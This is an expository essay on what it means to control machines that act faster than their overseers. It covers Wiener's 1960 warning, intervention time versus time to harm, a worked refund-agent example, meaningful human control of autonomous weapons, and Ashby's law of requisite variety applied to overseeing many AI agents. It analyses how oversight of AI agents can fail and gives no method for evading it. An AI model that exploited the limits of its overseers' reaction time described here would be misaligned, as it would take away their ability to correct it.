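# What it means to control a system that acts faster than people can intervene

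## When a machine acts faster than its overseer

Many machines finish an action before a person can notice it, understand it and respond. Trading programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, and AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools) can issue long runs of commands that nobody reads at the time. Each of these machines still has an overseer, the person or body answerable for it and entitled to change or stop what it does. In what sense can an overseer who usually responds late still be in control? The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this problem in print in 1960.

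### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

Wiener's earlier book *Cybernetics* gave its name to the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. His short article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), disputes the argument that a machine must stay subject to its makers, who can interfere with it or change its policy whenever they like. People drew this conclusion from the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put into it.

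Wiener argued that machines that learn do surprise the people who build them, noting that checkers programs of the time could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He also made an argument about speed that does not depend on machines being original. He allowed that people may, in principle, be able to understand any machine they can build "sooner or later". But machines perform some tasks far faster than people do, so people may understand what a machine did only long after the task is over, when criticism can no longer change the result. In his example, a driver sees a wall, but the car may hit it before he can react. Wiener concluded that human understanding of machines has to keep pace with their performance if it is to ward off disasters.

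Wiener then compared the late overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up, because they don't get the signals from muscles, tendons and organs that show the body's position and whether it is about to fall. Wiener thought this could be as great a deprivation as paralysis. An overseer with a working off switch but no timely information is similarly able to act but unable to tell when to do so. Wiener therefore warned that we "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

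In two of his illustrations, human control fails at different points. The sorcerer's apprentice knows something is wrong when his enchanted broom will not stop carrying water, but if he had to search his master's library for the spell that stops it, he might drown before he found it. The owner of an automatic bottle factory could halt production on any day, but he learns that he should have done so six months earlier only when he is left with a ruinous pile of unsold bottles.

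The gravest case in the article is nuclear war. Wiener expected that learning machines might one day help decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and pointed out that they couldn't be trained on real wars, since fighting enough of them would probably leave no one alive. The machines would have to train on war games, and one could then win on points at the cost of national survival. The historian Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats the article as a symbol of a new conception of people and machines in that decade, when fear of the hydrogen bomb merged with worry about automation. Wiener advised that if a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to interfere, people should be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

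Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener described, replied to him in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from these by rules the programmer specified. He adds that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of the machine that has not been put in. *The Original AI Doomer*, a Pessimists Archive newsletter piece about Wiener's warnings, gives a version of that line that includes the words "Wiener to the contrary", which confirms that Samuel was answering Wiener.

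These passages respond to the claim about originality but don't mention speed, so the claim about timing still stands even if Samuel was right on every point. A payroll program, like a car, has no will. If it has a misplaced decimal point, it can follow its instructions exactly and still may empty the account before anyone looks.

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article, reports Samuel's explanation of why his own program beat him. With its memory, accuracy and "prodigious speed", it could finish in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel also said that people's control over a mechanical brain will grow to the extent that their understanding grows. Wiener could have accepted this, but he worried about when the understanding would arrive.

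The gap did not close later either. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on an earlier and calmer Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) wrote that the computer was a million times as fast as the brain, but he drew no conclusion about control from this. In the same set of drafts, he dismissed Wiener's later warnings as an "almost paranoid obsession".

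Still, Samuel's position contains a possible reply to the timing argument, though he did not put it that way. If a machine's behaviour follows from instructions people gave it beforehand, an overseer can control the machine before it starts, and being slow afterwards matters less. How much less depends on how well people can predict what the machine will do when it follows those instructions.

### Intervention time and time to harm

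Wiener's argument depends on the feedback loop, in which a system senses the state of the world, decides how to respond, acts, and then senses the result. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again. A person supervising a machine forms a second, much slower loop around the machine's own. Many control rooms are designed so that the operator adjusts the instructions from time to time while the computer handles everything urgent.

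Whether the outer loop is quick enough depends on two durations. Intervention time is the time an overseer needs to notice, understand, decide and act, plus the time until the act takes effect, as when a car keeps rolling after the driver presses the brake. Time to harm runs from the start of a wrong action until its damage can no longer be prevented. A system is too fast for its overseer only when intervention time exceeds time to harm.

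Under this definition, whether a machine is too fast depends very little on how many operations it performs per second. A program that wrongly changes ten thousand files in a second is not too fast if the company keeps yesterday's copies for a month and nobody needs the files before next week. Wiener's bottle factory presumably ran at an ordinary pace, but it was too fast because its owner took half a year to find out what it was doing. A machine can also become too fast without any change in how it works, if its owner connects it to something more valuable or to something whose changes nobody can undo.

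The comparison is harder to make in practice because intervention time varies. An overseer who typically needs a minute will sometimes need ten, and the slow responses are the ones that cause harm. The overseer may also never notice the problem. If nothing on the screen looks wrong, the intervention time has no upper limit, as with the ataxic patient.

Overseers can also fall behind changes to a system, not just its individual actions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the term "control lag" for cases where consequential changes to deployed AI systems come faster than people can assess each one and put an adequate response in place. Sienicki and Sienicki add that lag alone does not show that control has failed, because existing restrictions may already cover a change, or the developer may hold it back until the safeguards are ready. Similarly, an overseer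 who reacts seconds too slowly to stop an action has not necessarily lost control, since that depends on what the machine can do in the meantime.

### An example with payments

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay refunds. The agent can send up to 40 payments a second, each of at most $50, and nobody can recall a payment once it is sent. A corrupted file then causes the agent to pay the wrong people. The overseer needs 90 seconds to stop it: perhaps 30 to see the alert, 40 to understand what is happening, 10 to decide, and 10 for the stop command to take effect. By then the agent has sent up to 3,600 payments.

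Exposure = payments per second × largest payment × intervention time = 40 × $50 × 90 = $180,000

This is the worst case, with the agent at full speed and every payment at the maximum. It also assumes that the loss grows at a constant rate. If errors cause further errors, each second of delay adds more to the loss than the one before.

If the company can bear a loss of $5,000, the agent, at $2,000 a second, reaches that sum in 2.5 seconds. The time to harm is therefore 2.5 seconds, and the overseer, who takes 90 seconds, is 36 times too slow. For a company that could bear a loss of $180,000, the same overseer would be fast enough to control the same agent. If the bank allowed an hour to recall payments, 90 seconds would be enough for either company.

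Dividing any one of the formula's three factors by 36 reduces the exposure to $5,000. The company can install an automatic stop that works within 2.5 seconds, slow the agent to about 1.1 payments a second, or cap each payment at about $1.39. Each option corresponds to a different conception of control.

The automatic stop is a form of regulation, in which an automatic feedback loop keeps chosen quantities within limits that people have set. Here the loop might measure the money going to accounts the company has never paid before, and halt the agent when the total crosses a threshold. This type of rule is called a circuit breaker. The agent can still act at full speed, but the stop catches only faults that show up in the quantity it measures. In general, a regulator needs enough distinct responses to match the disturbances it must cancel, a condition known as requisite variety.

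Slowing the agent is a form of pacing, which means slowing or pausing a system until people can keep up with it. The overseer's 90-second response is now fast enough, and nobody had to predict which fault would occur. However, the agent's capacity drops from about 3.5 million payments a day to 96,000, even on days when nothing is wrong.

The cap is control by constraint, which removes actions or states beforehand so that no choice the system makes can reach them. It works even if nobody notices the fault, but a refund service that cannot pay out more than $1.39 is of little use. A more sensible constraint would be to give the agent its own account with $5,000 and no overdraft. That suits an agent with light traffic, but at full speed the agent would empty the account every 2.5 seconds, and whoever refilled it would again be overseeing a system that acts faster than they can intervene.

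Two older conceptions of control remain, both closer to what people ordinarily mean by being in charge. Under direct command, a person chooses or approves each action, or can cancel it before it takes effect. If checking one payment takes five seconds, approving 40 a second would occupy 200 people at once. Cancelling takes less work. The company could hold every payment for two minutes, which would give the overseer time to cancel the bad ones and make customers wait only slightly longer. This works only for actions that can be delayed, such as refunds, and not for urgent ones such as braking a car.

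Command in advance means that a person sets the system's aims, limits, place and duration before it starts and does not intervene while it runs. The company would decide whom the agent may pay, how much, and during which hours, and then leave it alone. Wiener's advice about making sure of the purpose applies to this kind of control. Command in advance is easy to confuse with constraint, since people set both beforehand. An instruction to pay only listed customers is a command in advance, and the agent may misread it. If the bank refuses transfers to anyone else, that is a constraint, which holds even if the agent misreads its instructions.

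### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation also sort arrangements by the person's role while the machine runs. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can watch the system and stop it. A person out of the loop neither approves the system's actions nor watches to stop them.

The first of these positions is the safest in one respect, because the machine has to wait for approval and so cannot outrun anybody. But the pressure to act quickly then falls on the reviewer. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that approval becomes a formality unless the reviewer has good enough evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene, and some way to change the result. A clerk facing 40 requests a second would officially be in the loop but would approve requests without judging them.

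Whether someone on the loop can prevent harm depends on how her intervention time compares with the time to harm. The overseer who needs 90 seconds cannot keep the loss under $5,000, but she can stop the fault long before it has run for an hour and cost $7.2 million. Late intervention limits the total damage, which is useful when the early damage is bearable but helps little when the first wrong action is the catastrophe.

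An overseer can be out of the loop without having given up control. If the refund agent can draw only on a $5,000 account, the company will lose less with a sleeping overseer than it would with an alert one and no limit. The labels describe a person's position but not how much that person can determine. One person may also have several positions in relation to the same machine. The refund agent's overseer could be out of the loop for single payments, on the loop for the hourly total, and in the loop whenever someone proposes to raise the limit.

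## Arguments that control is command, given now or in advance

The most familiar view of control is that an overseer needs direct command. People have debated this view most closely in the case of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once someone has switched them on. The philosopher Peter Asaro defends it, holding that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) report in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, quotes his further conditions that the operator must have enough time to deliberate, be trained and well informed, and answer for the decision.

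### Deciding each act

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, give three reasons for having a person decide whether a weapon attacks. The first is that she can catch errors a machine would miss. Testers have got image-recognition systems to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, mistakes a soldier would notice at once. So even a weapon that made fewer errors than soldiers overall might attack something no soldier would have attacked. The second is that a court can try the person who decided if the attack turns out to be a crime. The third is that she will at least have considered whether the target should live or die. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom they quote, finds it profoundly disrespectful to the victim when nobody has.

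None of this works unless the operator can refuse. Speed can take that power away even if she still has the button, as it would for the clerk facing 40 refund requests a second. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, imagine two weapons that choose their own targets after a person has set the general terms. Nobody can override Weapon A, and an operator has only a very short time to override Weapon B. If that window is shorter than her intervention time, she can only veto everything or veto at random, and neither amounts to judging the particular strike.

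Devitt accepts that soldiers and pilots can train themselves to make some ethical decisions quickly, but argues that training does not speed up slow, reflective reasoning in the same way. She adds that people who oversee a system they can't keep up with may stop intervening even when things seem to be going badly, because they don't want the blame.

The other option is to make the machine wait, but an interceptor facing an incoming missile cannot. Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, argues that demanding direct control over every attack would therefore outlaw missile defences that armed forces have used for decades, along with cyber defences that are useless unless they act on their own. He calls the demand a ban in disguise. This is a good argument that the demand would sacrifice important defences, but it doesn't show that any earlier decision is an adequate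 substitute for the one the operator has no time to make.

### Direct and indirect control

Firlej and Taeihagh studied American policy on weapons and self-driving cars between 2012 and 2018 and found two kinds of control in it. Under direct control, a person operates the system or can override it, on the spot or remotely. Under indirect control, people shape the system's behaviour before anyone uses it. They test the hardware and software, review whether using the system would be lawful, and perhaps write in ethical rules for cases such as an unavoidable car crash. The premise of indirect control is that people can justifiably trust a reliable and predictable machine without understanding how it works.

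A single case will help to test this and the arguments that follow. Suppose a commander sends an anti-tank drone over one square of the map for one hour at night. It has no radio link, so nobody can call it back. Its sensors pick up radar reflections, engine noise and vibrations in the ground, which lets it tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm machine. (Wood uses a weapon like this as an example, and also mentions a one-hour shut-off and a single grid square.)

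The commander has no direct control over the drone once it launches, so any control she has must be indirect. Only part of that control comes from the design stage. Testers can measure how often the drone confuses tanks with bulldozers, but they can't know whether there will be a bulldozer in that square tonight. A drone that is reliable over a desert may be dangerous over farmland, even with the same code. The commander chooses the hour and place after the drone is designed and before it acts. This choice is command in advance, and the typology has no separate place for it.

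### Wood's argument from limits

Wood borrows a distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, control requires people only in the policy loop.

Wood starts from the premise that machines execute processes rather than make decisions, so he asks whether those processes carry out what a person wanted. A thermostat set to 72°F adjusts the heating without further instruction, and the person who set it still controls the temperature. He then lists ways a deployer can limit what a weapon might do. An aircraft with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. A drone sent out at night is unlikely to encounter farmers at work. The deployer can also require several sensors to agree before an attack, raise the confidence threshold, or load a list of markings that identify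 what the weapon must not strike. Wood concludes that someone who understands the weapon, can reasonably foresee its effects and limits it accordingly has meaningful control of it, even if nobody can reach it after launch. He calls a system used in this way "will-extending".

Wood's argument explicitly assumes that the people involved act in good faith and that the weapon does not learn in the field. A weapon that changed its own behaviour during the mission might no longer follow the policy its commander approved.

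His list also mixes constraints, such as the aircraft's range, with commands given in advance, such as the list of protected markings. The one-hour limit could be either. If a timer cuts the power, the limit holds even when the software fails. But if the software has to decide that the hour is over, the commander is relying on the same system she is trying to limit.

If a farmer drives a combine harvester into the square twenty minutes after launch, the commander still controls the drone on Wood's account, although nobody fully controls outcomes. The commander knew the drone could mistake a harvester for a target, chose the night to make that unlikely, and accepted the remaining risk, much as a soldier does when throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing.

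That seems right about the grenade. But Wood also says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and merely uses it with gross negligence. This is hard to reconcile with his requirement that the user reasonably foresee what the weapon will do. If firing blindly counts as meaningful control, the word "meaningful" adds very little to "control". The foreseeability requirement is the better part of his account, and it makes the commander's control depend on how much she knows about the square and how long that knowledge stays accurate.

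A rough calculation shows why the hour matters. Suppose heavy civilian vehicles enter the square at random, once every ten hours on average.

Chance that at least one enters during a mission of t hours = 1 − e^(−t/10)

For one hour this comes to about 10 percent, and for nine hours about 59 percent. Nine hours is realistic, since Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the Israeli Harpy NG as able to circle for up to that long in search of enemy radars. If a larger area brings in proportionally more traffic, one hour over nine squares carries the same risk as nine hours over one. The formula leaves out whether the drone would notice the vehicle and attack it, but it shows that limits on time and place can keep the mission short and small enough for the commander's picture of the square to stay roughly accurate, which an instruction to avoid civilians can't do.

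### Devitt's advance control directives

Wood says little about how a commander should reach such a decision. Devitt proposes a procedure modeled on advance care directives, documents in which patients state which treatments they would want or refuse if they became unable to decide. A directive gives patients authority over what others do to them when they can't be consulted. Devitt asks whether a commander could similarly take responsibility for what a machine will do when the commander can't follow it.

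One of her premises is that a sense of agency can last, as when someone who plants a garden feels responsible for the harvest six months later. Another is that commanders are morally responsible only if they decide freely, know the circumstances and are capable of the task. A commander given partial information to suit somebody else's agenda hasn't really authorised anything, just as a misled patient hasn't really consented.

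To meet these conditions, Devitt would use simulation to change the speed at which people experience the machine. Working with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, a commander could go through a very fast system's decisions in slow motion, or watch weeks of a slow undersea patrol in a short session. The commander would then sign an advance control directive describing the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's aims and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which function, and what records the system must keep. Devitt claims that if a use is justified at all, a directive should set out the justification. She doesn't claim that having a directive makes any particular weapon acceptable.

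The drone's directive could specify more than the hour and the square. In Devitt's scheme, the system compares what it senses with the conditions described in advance and identifies any difference. The commander, who expects two tanks, might therefore order the drone to break off if it detects more than two heavy engines. That rule might save the farmer if the harvester arrived while both tanks were there, but not if one tank had already left, because the drone would still count two engines.

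Devitt herself reports a lot of evidence that care directives, the medical model, fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life, and it is very hard to discuss every possible combination of illness and treatment beforehand. She replies that machines differ from patients because people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and it will not change its mind about the directive.

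The first part of this reply is sound, but the second seems to me to support the opposite conclusion. When a care directive doesn't fit the situation, a relative or a doctor is usually there to ask what the patient would have wanted. Nobody has that role for the drone, so its steadfastness is a drawback in exactly the cases the commander failed to foresee. The analogy is also weak on consent, since a patient accepts risks to herself, while a commander mostly accepts them on behalf of other people. Devitt answers that the commander risks legal liability and moral injury. Those risks may make her more careful, but the farmer still hasn't consented to any risk.

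The time needed to study each square also limits how many drones a commander can authorise. If she needs 40 minutes to study a square properly and each authorisation lasts an hour, she can keep only one drone in the air. Devitt expects armed forces to build up a library of directives, which would save time, but a commander who signs twenty ready-made directives an hour has three minutes for each. Approval could then become a formality before launch instead of one during the attack.

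### Tracking and tracing

Since 2013, when the British organisation Article 36 began to call for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, much of this debate has been about what the phrase means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer the most influential philosophical definition. They take it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action only if whatever produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see a good reason to go out and help an injured stranger but be unable to do it, so her behaviour doesn't respond to reasons. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the toss her own method, so she can't blame the coin for the result.

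Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these ideas into two necessary conditions for control over a machine.

Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The condition concerns what the system would do if circumstances were different. If there were children at the target, the system would register them and act accordingly, and if there were none, it would not report any. Good results alone don't show that a system meets this condition. They describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error, by checking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking doesn't have to be perfect, but people have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. The relevant reasons may be those of designers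 or legislators rather than the operator.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of what she chose earlier.

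Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition specifies when the person has to act. A system can be disposed to respond to the right facts while nobody is watching, and a person can have the necessary understanding an hour or a year beforehand. "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" says explicitly that control in the morally relevant sense doesn't require someone close to the effect in space or time, and it agrees with Asaro's critics on this point. But the paper, published in 2018, also says that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition if they started attacks unsupervised in surroundings as disorderly as a modern battlefield.

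In a desert with no civilian vehicles, "attack heavy vehicles" and "attack tanks" pick out the same objects, so the drone may respond to the commander's reasons well enough. On farmland it fails, because it would still attack if the tank were a harvester. Choosing where the system operates therefore helps, and the paper recommends the same approach for civilian systems. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control on a road that keeps cyclists out.

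Wood rejects the tracking condition. The thermostat in his example doesn't respond to moral reasons, but if a colleague with a medical condition falls ill in a cold office, the owner has neglected a duty, not lost control of the heating. He adds that the law of war doesn't require a weapon to respond to reasons. Part of this disagreement disappears because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their condition to the people and the machine together. A commander who keeps the drone away from farms supplies some of the responsiveness that the drone lacks. The remaining dispute is about facts that change after launch. Wood considers a harvester that arrives late to be a risk the commander took, whereas under the tracking condition it shows that her control had a gap from the start.

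Tracing is also more demanding than it may look. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would need to weigh before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, the training of the staff, and whether the enemy could tamper with the software. A rule can make the general responsible even if she doesn't know these things.

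### Stricter norms

Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a view they attribute to the Dutch government, that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. They say this may work for targets whose existence and location are known beforehand. It works badly for targets of opportunity, which the weapon has to find, and worst for weapons that circle for hours. A state owes civilians care throughout an attack, but after launch no one acting for it can influence what happens.

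They don't want one rule for all weapons, though, because a ban on any autonomy would cover defences against incoming shells, which few people object to. They propose a high level of human control over selecting and attacking targets as the default, with exceptions only where states agree that less control is enough for a particular weapon and use. A drone sent against a radar station on a known, isolated site might qualify for an exception, but the same drone hunting for tanks near villages probably would not, even for an hour. The proposal shifts the burden of proof, so that uncertainty about how a weapon will behave counts against releasing it. I think this is the strongest answer to Wood, because it accepts that advance limits can establish control but requires those who want to release the weapon to show that they do.

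The political theorist Elke Schwarz makes the more radical objection that autonomous weapons erode the moral agency that control presupposes. If she is right, better directives won't help much, because the people who write them will gradually stop making moral judgements of their own. Wood has a similar worry about decision-support systems, which recommend targets for people to approve. He says that a person who simply defers to the machine has become a cog in it. But he believes autonomous weapons are different in kind, because the deployer must think through the whole engagement beforehand.

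That difference depends on how people plan. Suppose a recommendation program picks the square, the hour and the sensor settings, and the commander signs the plan. The drone would then carry out a decision that she had already handed over to the program. How often this happens is an empirical question that neither Schwarz's argument nor Wood's settles.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the drone destroys the harvester and kills the farmer. If a soldier had knowingly done this, a court might convict him of a war crime. But the drone isn't a person, and the commander didn't intend the death. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, which occurs when nobody can fairly be held answerable for a harm because the machine did something that no one intended or foresaw.

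Amoroso and Tamburrini explain how the gap would arise in a trial. International criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, and each defendant might have a true defence. The commander can say that a bizarre perceptual error by the weapon broke the link between her order and the result. The manufacturer, programmers and officials who reviewed the weapon can say that their roles were limited, or that nobody could have tested it against every situation.

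One reply focuses on the decision to launch a weapon rather than on the strike. The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander will use such weapons only where the weapons can identify conditions that are sufficient to make killing permissible, and that a commander who uses one anywhere else is responsible for the damage. Johannes Himmelreich replies that a commander controls an outcome if she could give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not come about without that order. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that both replies rely on the commander knowing what kind of situation she is in, which she often won't know in a crowded and fast-changing battle.

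In the drone case, responsibility depends on who knew what. If the commander knew that the drone confuses harvesters with tanks and sent it over farmland during the harvest, she is clearly responsible, and there is no gap. If the manufacturer knew and didn't tell her, responsibility traces back to the manufacturer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a harder case, in which the programmers understand the weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so nobody meets the tracing condition. Training could close this kind of gap, since it exists only because of how people have divided the work.

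The hardest case is when everybody did their job and the drone still made an error that no reasonable test would have revealed. Wood would call this bad luck, which occurs with every weapon. That reply is fair when the error is rare and the tests were good, but it is less convincing if the people who released the drone knew its behaviour was hard to predict. They could foresee that something would go wrong, even if they couldn't foresee what. They can be held morally responsible for taking that risk, but a criminal court that requires intent or knowledge may still be unable to convict them.

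Amoroso and Tamburrini say that having the state pay for all the damage, whoever was at fault, would compensate victims but not replace criminal law, which also condemns the act and punishes individuals. The problem is easier for a company that lets an agent pay refunds, because the people it has wronged mostly want their money back.

### Whether more control is always better

The philosopher Sven Nyholm has asked whether more control is always better, and the accounts above give several reasons to think it isn't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a commander could carry out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the law of war. The weapon does what she wants and she understands what it does, so she meets both of their conditions for control. She has complete control in this case, but the victims would have been safer if she had had less.

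Giving the person on the spot more control can also make a system worse at its task. Modern airliners carry systems that steer them away from other aircraft. The usual policy is for pilots to defer to the system in a split-second emergency, although they can override it, for instance when the other pilot is obviously ignoring his own system. A pilot who insisted on judging each manoeuvre would have more direct command but be more likely to collide with another aircraft. A pilot's responsibility is mostly to check before the flight, or rely on others to check, that the aircraft will let her do what she ought to do.

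## Arguments that control is regulation

When an airliner's collision-avoidance system steers it away from another aircraft, nobody has chosen that particular manoeuvre, but the two aircraft stay as far apart as people want. Researchers in cybernetics, the field Wiener named, built a general account of control on cases like this. In their view, regulation lets a person control something very fast, and the person's own speed matters much less as long as the automatic loop can correct for disturbances to the quantities it must hold steady.

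### Feedback and homeostasis

A thermostat works by negative feedback, which means that it acts against any difference between the temperature people want and the temperature it measures. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a position paper that applies cybernetics to AI agents, write the rule as a formula:

Correction = gain × (target − measured value)

Suppose the gain is 0.5 kilowatts per degree and the room is at 17°C when its owner wants 20°C. The heater supplies 1.5 kilowatts, and it supplies less as the room warms. With positive feedback, the correction has the wrong sign, so the difference grows, as when a microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker it feeds and the sound builds into a howl.

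Under this rule, a room that needs 1 kilowatt to stay warm on a cold day will remain 2 degrees below its target, because the heater supplies that much only when the room is that far below. Engineers can remove this lasting shortfall by adding a correction for accumulated past errors, but the heater still can't respond until the temperature has started to fall.

Roger Conant, an American engineer, and W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) that regulation by error can never be perfect, because an error has to occur before the regulator can act. A regulator that senses the cause of a disturbance can, in principle, act before there is any error. For example, a cow's brain contains a centre that generates more heat when the cow's blood cools. But if someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, the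 temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because the nerves in its skin have already detected the cold.

This difference matters most when harm can happen quickly. A circuit breaker that counts the money a refund agent sends to unfamiliar accounts responds to an error, so the company always loses something before the breaker trips. A program that checks incoming files for corruption responds to a cause and might prevent even the first wrong payment, but only if somebody thought to check for that cause.

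The physiologist Walter Cannon used the word homeostasis for the body's ability to keep the conditions it needs roughly steady. Ashby gave the idea a mathematical form. An organism has a few essential variables, such as blood temperature, and it dies if they go too far out of range. The body has to act only when they approach the edge of that range. A company's cash or a reactor's temperature can be essential in the same way.

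### The homeostat

An ordinary thermostat can't recover from bad wiring. If an electrician connects it backwards, it heats a room that is already too hot. In March 1948, at Barnwood House Hospital, Ashby finished building a machine that could recover from this kind of fault.

His homeostat had four connected units, which he made from Royal Air Force bomb-control equipment. Each unit had a magnet on top that could swing away from a central position, and the positions of the four magnets were the machine's essential variables. Pushing one magnet disturbed the others through the connections. If the connections were stabilising, all four magnets returned to the centre. If they weren't, a magnet swung past its limit, and the machine changed its connections at random until it reached a combination that brought the magnets back.

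Ashby called this property ultrastability. The machine had a fast loop that corrected the magnets and a slow loop that changed the fast loop when those corrections failed. Neither loop contained any information about what had gone wrong, so the machine could recover from faults Ashby had not foreseen. He speculated that a perfected version might one day play chess better than its designer.

But searching at random takes time. Suppose each of the four variables has an even chance of being stable under a random set of connections, and each trial takes ten seconds. One combination in 16 will work, so the search will last 160 seconds on average. If forty variables all affected one another, only one combination in about a trillion would work, and the search would take some 350,000 years. Dividing the forty into ten groups of four that barely affect one another would cut the search to several minutes.

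During the search, the essential variables keep leaving their bounds, so a system can rely on ultrastability only if it can survive outside those bounds until the search succeeds. A homeostat can tolerate a few bad swings of a magnet, but a missile defence or a company with 2.5 seconds before an unbearable loss cannot tolerate similar errors while it searches.

### The law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) works out how many different responses a regulator needs. He treats regulation as a game in which a disturbance occurs first, the regulator responds, and a table gives the outcome for each combination of disturbance and response.

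Suppose the sun would heat a room to 1 to 9 whole degrees above its target, and the air conditioner has settings that remove 2, 5 or 8 degrees. The table gives the remaining error for each combination, with the best setting in bold.

| Heat from the sun | Remove 2 | Remove 5 | Remove 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **−1** | −4 | −7 |
| 2 | **0** | −3 | −6 |
| 3 | **+1** | −2 | −5 |
| 4 | +2 | **−1** | −4 |
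| 5 | +3 | **0** | −3 |
| 6 | +4 | **+1** | −2 |
| 7 | +5 | +2 | **−1** |
| 8 | +6 | +3 | **0** |
| 9 | +7 | +4 | **+1** |

If the air conditioner always picks the best setting, the room ends up one degree too cold, exactly right or one degree too warm. This reduces nine disturbances to three outcomes, and no other way of choosing among the three settings could leave fewer. Under any one setting, the nine amounts of sun produce nine different temperatures, so a given temperature appears at most once in each column. Since there are three columns, it can be the outcome for at most three of the nine disturbances.

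Ashby calls the number of distinct possibilities variety. Measured in logarithms, the division of nine by three becomes a subtraction:

V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(regulator)

This is the law of requisite variety. In bits, nine disturbances have a variety of about 3.17 and three responses a variety of about 1.58. The difference is about 1.58 bits, which corresponds to three outcomes. Ashby points out that the law does not depend on experiment, because it follows from how one can arrange entries in a table. No invention could make it false, although a real situation may not fit the table.

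The law sets only a lower limit on the number of outcomes. In Ashby's table of nine disturbances and three responses, even the best choice of responses leaves five. The law also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes are. An air conditioner that removed 0, 1 or 2 degrees could reduce the outcomes to three too, but the room would be 1, 4 or 7 degrees too warm. A regulator needs fewer responses when some error is acceptable. An owner who accepts an error of one degree needs only three settings, instead of the nine required for exactly the right temperature.

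The argument assumes that under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* also covers the case where this fails. If each outcome can appear k times in a column, the minimum falls by a further log k. A kill switch is the extreme case. Switching off the refund agent stops any more money from leaving, whatever has gone wrong with it. A single response can therefore deal with every fault, including faults the overseer doesn't understand. This works only for machines that are safe when off, so it wouldn't help the pilot of an aircraft in flight.

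### One person and many agents

Ashby restates the law in terms of communication. A regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity to carry information from the disturbance to the response. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the enemy's ten million. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day, so he couldn't fully counter the enemy's manoeuvres even with complete intelligence.

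The same arithmetic applies to a person overseeing AI agents. Suppose 20 agents each meet a new situation every ten seconds, and each situation calls for one of eight equally likely responses. Choosing a response takes three bits, and two situations arise each second, so the overseer would need to supply 6 bits a second. If she takes five seconds to choose each response, she supplies 0.6 bits a second, enough to regulate only two of the 20 agents.

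Her task is easier if most situations need nothing from her. If "carry on" is the right response 99 times in 100, and the other seven responses are equally likely the rest of the time, the requirement falls to about 0.22 bits a second, well within her capacity. But she would need a program to pick out the one situation in a hundred that requires a different response, and she would then depend on that program. Problems can also come in bursts, which the average doesn't reflect. If one corrupted file disrupts all 20 agents at once, she needs 100 seconds to respond to them all.

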